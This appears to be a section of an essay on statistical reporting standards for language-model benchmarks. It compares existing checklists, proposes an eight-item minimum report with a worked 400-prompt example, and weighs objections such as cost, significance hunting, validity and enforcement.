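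*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced new tests for language models. The papers were selected from 46,114 at six leading conferences through a keyword search, screening by GPT-4o mini and a final reading by 29 experts. Only 16.0% of the 445, or about 71 papers, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The usual margin of error also assumes that researchers drew the test cases at random, and few did. About 17% of the papers used random sampling for at least some of their cases, and 7% used it for all of them. Nearly half (46%) selected at least some cases by a rule, which can shift scores in the ways described earlier. Another 12% relied entirely on whatever data was easy to get.

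The review covers papers that present benchmarks, so it doesn't measure how often papers that propose new methods test their gains. It also leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist with eight parts. In the part on statistics, they tell authors to report the sample size and justify its statistical power, give uncertainty estimates for all the main scores, describe any human raters, and choose measures that reflect disagreement over subjective labels. Authors would publish the completed checklist as an appendix and explain any item they skipped.

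The paper's example shows how easily authors could satisfy these items without giving readers what they need. The paper applies the checklist to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and credits the benchmark with a large and diverse sample and standard deviations over several runs. But a large sample doesn't replace a power calculation, and standard deviations over repeated runs leave out the noise from the choice of questions.

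### What the existing standards cover

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, rejects papers without review if they lack its checklist, which has 16 questions in the 2026 version. Authors should support their main claims with error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests. They should explain what source of variation the error bars capture, how they calculated them, and whether they show standard deviations or standard errors. They should also describe how they split their data, and disclose whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments, for instance on failed ones. No question covers how many test cases there are or whether they are related. A paper can truthfully answer "yes" to the question on error bars if it reports an interval over five training seeds, even if it uses a single set of 400 related test cases.

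ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for major language research conferences, based its own checklist largely on the NeurIPS version from 2021.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a 28-criterion standard for how system cards report tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It is the most explicit of the five about the analysed sample. Developers should state how many different items they tested the model on, how many the full test contains, and how they chose the subset. If an AI judge graded the answers, they should also say whether anyone compared it with human graders or another AI judge, and how well the two agreed.

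STREAM's summary checklist has no item on related test cases. One of its model answers describes a test with 48 questions, each with about six laboratory steps to check for errors. If a developer scored every step separately, the scores would be equivalent to between 48 and about 288 independent cases, depending on how strongly the steps within a question are correlated. With a correlation of 0.2, they would be equivalent to about 144.

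Government bodies have also started to issue voluntary guidance. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft called AI 800-2. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the benchmark covers. It also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual items. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urged NIST to add the variation between runs on each task, since one model may fail the same tasks in every run while another with the same accuracy fails different ones each time.

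*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the most detailed official advice for outside evaluators. The Network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It advises evaluators to choose the number of test items by power analysis where possible, check AI judges against human judges on a representative sample, keep full logs, and record which settings they tried and discarded.

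It also advises them to adjust prompts and settings on one part of the data and report results from another, which prevents the winner's curse. Its rule of thumb is to use 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, though it says the absolute size of the sets matters more. On a benchmark of 400 cases, that split would leave 80 to 120 for the comparison, and with 20% disagreement the smallest detectable difference would be 11 to 14 points. The Network's guidance excludes refusal tests and tests of how models tend to behave, so it doesn't cover many of the safety comparisons in the previous section.

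The table compares the standards, using Miller's five main recommendations and the summary checklist for STREAM.

| Information | Miller | NeurIPS | STREAM | Bean and colleagues | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases analysed | through power analysis | no | yes | yes | through power analysis |
| How the authors chose them | no | data splits | yes | representative sampling | data splits |
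| Number of people or clusters | clustered standard errors | no | no | no | no |
| Uncertainty | of the paired difference | of the main results | of scores | of scores | of results |
| Power or smallest detectable difference | yes | no | no | yes | yes, where possible |
| Comparisons tried | no | total computing | no | no | settings tried |
| Check of the AI judge | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Case-level results | no | data and code | one example | no | kept in logs |

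### A minimum report

The first item is a flow table from the headline size to the analysed sample. Medical researchers already publish something similar. Under the CONSORT guidelines for clinical trials, a diagram shows how many patients the researchers considered, assigned to each treatment, lost along the way and finally analysed. For the example with 400 cases and 100 users, suppose that two methods write answers to users' prompts and an AI judge decides whether each answer suits the user. The table might look like this:

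| Step | Prompts | Users | Reason for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | – |
| Kept out of training | 20,000 | 1,000 | the rest trained the models |
| Users with at least ten prompts | 18,400 | 640 | too little history for the others |
| Random draw, four prompts per user | 400 | 100 | cost of judging |
| Judge reached a verdict on both answers | 400 | 100 | no losses |

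This keeps readers from assuming that the comparison is as precise as one based on a million prompts. It also shows where comparisons were lost for reasons that may depend on the result, such as ties and unreadable answers. One extra table row in the AlignX paper would have shown whether GPT-4 decided 138 or 296 of the 400 comparisons.

Second, a paper should report the rule for choosing the subset and the random seed, the number that lets anyone repeat a computer's random draw. The rule shows whether a filter could have favoured one method, and the seed shows that the draw was random. But an author could still try 20 seeds and report only the one with the best result. Authors can rule this out by fixing the seed in a preregistration or publishing it before they run the test.

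Third, a paper should report the number of people and other clusters, such as templates or source documents, and the smallest and largest number of cases per cluster. Without these numbers, readers can't tell 400 unrelated prompts from 40 prompts by each of ten people. The paper should also report the correlation between paired differences within a cluster.

The fourth item is the paired difference with its confidence interval. Without it, readers may compare two separate intervals and miss a real difference. For right-or-wrong scores, authors can add four counts: both methods right, only A right, only B right, and neither right. Readers can use these to calculate a paired test. Anthropic also recommends publishing the correlation between the two models' scores, and reports values between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular tests. Readers can calculate that correlation from the four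 counts, and it is 0.60 in the 400-case example. For graded scores, authors need to give the correlation or the standard deviation of the differences.

The fifth item to report is the smallest detectable difference, so that readers don't mistake "no significant difference" for evidence that two methods are equally good. The calculation has to include the design effect, and it should use a disagreement rate from a pilot or from the test itself, not the observed gap.

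Sixth, authors should report how many comparisons they tried, which helps readers spot a best result presented as a typical one. Comparisons are hard to define because researchers look at their data in many informal ways. A workable rule is to count every result that could have replaced the headline one if it had looked better, including results from other benchmarks, judges, prompts, subgroups and versions of the method. Authors should report a separate count for the baseline.

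Seventh, a paper should report how often the AI judge agrees with human raters, separately for each method. A judge can agree with people 80% of the time overall and still favour one method's style. Authors should choose the cases to check at random and hide from the human raters which method wrote each answer.

Last, a paper should include a file with the result for every case. Each row needs a code for the case, a code for the user or source, and each method's score in each run. The file lets others correct mistakes in the analysis and apply better methods later. Without it, readers may have to guess the sample size from the decimals in a table, as with the 284 pairs behind SynthesizeMe's gain on Chatbot Arena. A file of 400 rows is only a few kilobytes, and if a test contains dangerous or private content, researchers can publish the scores without the prompts. Free tools such as Chandrahas's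 evalci can use this kind of table to run paired tests, compute confidence intervals that account for clusters, and correct for multiple comparisons.

### The 400-case example, before and after

A typical results paragraph for this comparison might read:

> Using a new dataset of one million prompts from 50,000 users, we show that A significantly outperforms B, scoring 55% against 50% (p = 0.025).

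Both scores are correct, and so is the p-value if the prompts are independent. With the missing information added, the same result might read:

> We compared A and B on 400 prompts, four from each of 100 users whose data we had not used in training. We drew the users and prompts at random (seed 17, fixed in advance) from 640 eligible users. The AI judge accepted both answers on 170 prompts, only A's on 50, only B's on 30, and neither on 150. A led by 5.0 points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 10.5, p = 0.075), allowing for a correlation of 0.2 between differences from the same user. The smallest difference we could detect with 80% power was 7.9 points. We had tried six prompt templates for each method on other users, but made only this comparison on these 100. People also marked both answers to one prompt per user. They accepted 54 of A's answers and 50 of B's, while the judge accepted 56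 and 51. People and the judge disagreed on 18 of A's answers and 19 of B's. The results favour A but do not establish that it is better for new users. The data file lists the verdicts for every prompt.

The second version is longer, but an abstract needs only one sentence of it: "On 400 prompts from 100 users, A scored 5 points higher than B (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 10.5)."

The full report also shows how the test could have been improved. With 640 eligible users, it could have used one prompt from each of 400 users instead of four from each of 100, which would have lowered the smallest detectable difference from 7.9 points to 6.3.

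On the 100 checked prompts, the judge exaggerated A's lead by one point, but the margin of error for that figure is about 12 points if the judge's errors on the two answers are independent. Those errors could therefore account for the whole 5-point lead, or mask a larger one. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 570 checked prompts, more than the test contains. A check of 100 prompts can reveal a badly biased judge, but for a lead this small it would be better to have people mark all 400.

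### Objections to reporting rules

The most common complaint is that reporting these items takes too many resources. NeurIPS accepts "too computationally expensive" as a reason for leaving out error bars. That is a fair reason not to retrain a large model five times, but it doesn't excuse omitting an interval over test cases, which authors can calculate from scores they already have. Of the eight items, only the judge check requires new data. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own standard and found that many criteria take only a few sentences to address.

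Reporting is a bigger burden when it shows that a test was too small, but authors can then make a more modest claim instead of running a larger test. The Network doesn't settle which practices evaluators with few resources should put first. Publishing the results for each case, with a code for each user, is a good candidate because outsiders can then calculate the paired difference, the effect of clustering and the smallest detectable difference.

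Others worry that statistical rules encourage researchers to hunt for significance. The machine learning researcher Ben Recht complains of "statistics creep" in the NeurIPS checklist. The 2021 version had one question about statistics, on error bars, and the 2023 version added statistical significance. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, considers the original question reasonable because some algorithms give stable results and others vary wildly from run to run, but sees the longer rules as an attempt by one research culture to strangle a more successful one.

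Machine learning has made great progress with few significance tests. Large gains that appear repeatedly on different benchmarks don't need them. A test is needed when the gain is a few points on 400 cases, and many gains in personalization papers are about that size.

If reviewers accept only papers with p-values below 0.05, the worry about significance hunting is justified, because small tests that pass this filter exaggerate their effects. The minimum report therefore sets no threshold, so an author can publish an interval that includes zero, such as −0.5 to 10.5. NeurIPS also accepts intervals in place of tests. Some readers will still check only whether the interval includes zero. Reporting how many comparisons were tried makes hunting easier to spot, but this depends on the authors' honesty.

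A third objection is that precision distracts from validity, which is whether a test measures the right thing. Bean and colleagues found that only 53% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and that fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Nearly half of the papers that gave a definition used a contested one, and Bean and colleagues name "harmlessness" as an example from alignment. A very precise score for a poorly defined quality is little use. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could fully meet their standard and still report a badly flawed test.

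Rules about statistical power could make tests less valid. Researchers who need more test cases may generate variants of the ones they have, and 47.5% of the benchmarks in the review already included synthetic examples to increase their size. Bean and colleagues note that a small, well-sampled test can be more valid than a large one. Reporting clusters removes most of the benefit of padding a test, because close variants add little to the effective sample size. But it doesn't establish whether the original questions were the right ones, so a paper needs a separate argument for validity.

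Enforcement is the hardest problem. NeurIPS rejects papers that lack the checklist, but a "no" or "not applicable" is generally not a reason for rejection, and reviewers treat the answers as one factor among several. Vague questions are also hard to apply consistently. When two of Bean's expert reviewers independently classified the same 46 papers, their average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean the same answer for about 76% of papers.

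Specific questions should work better, because a reviewer can see within seconds whether a paper gives the number of users, but needs time and expertise to decide whether it has "justified" its statistical power. McCaslin and colleagues therefore avoided vague prompts when they designed STREAM. They gave each criterion a minimum version and a full-credit version, and had five people score two published system cards with a late draft so that they could clarify the wording. Publishing case-level results reduces reviewers' work further, because any reader can then check the analysis.

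There is little direct evidence on whether checklists improve statistical practice in AI. McCaslin and colleagues call the reproducibility checklist that NeurIPS introduced in 2019 perhaps the most successful example, and note that conferences have widely adopted such standards. Adoption doesn't show that the papers got better. Of the 445 benchmark papers, 84% compared models without any measure of uncertainty, though most of the 445 probably appeared after NeurIPS began asking about error bars in 2021. The checklist may still have helped, since the share could have been higher before, and the papers came from several conferences with different rules.

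*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading models with STREAM's criteria. Those reports date from spring 2025, before the standard existed, so researchers could score later system cards the same way and look for improvement, but any improvement might have other causes. A conference could get a clearer answer by requiring the minimum report from a random half of its submissions and comparing the two halves.
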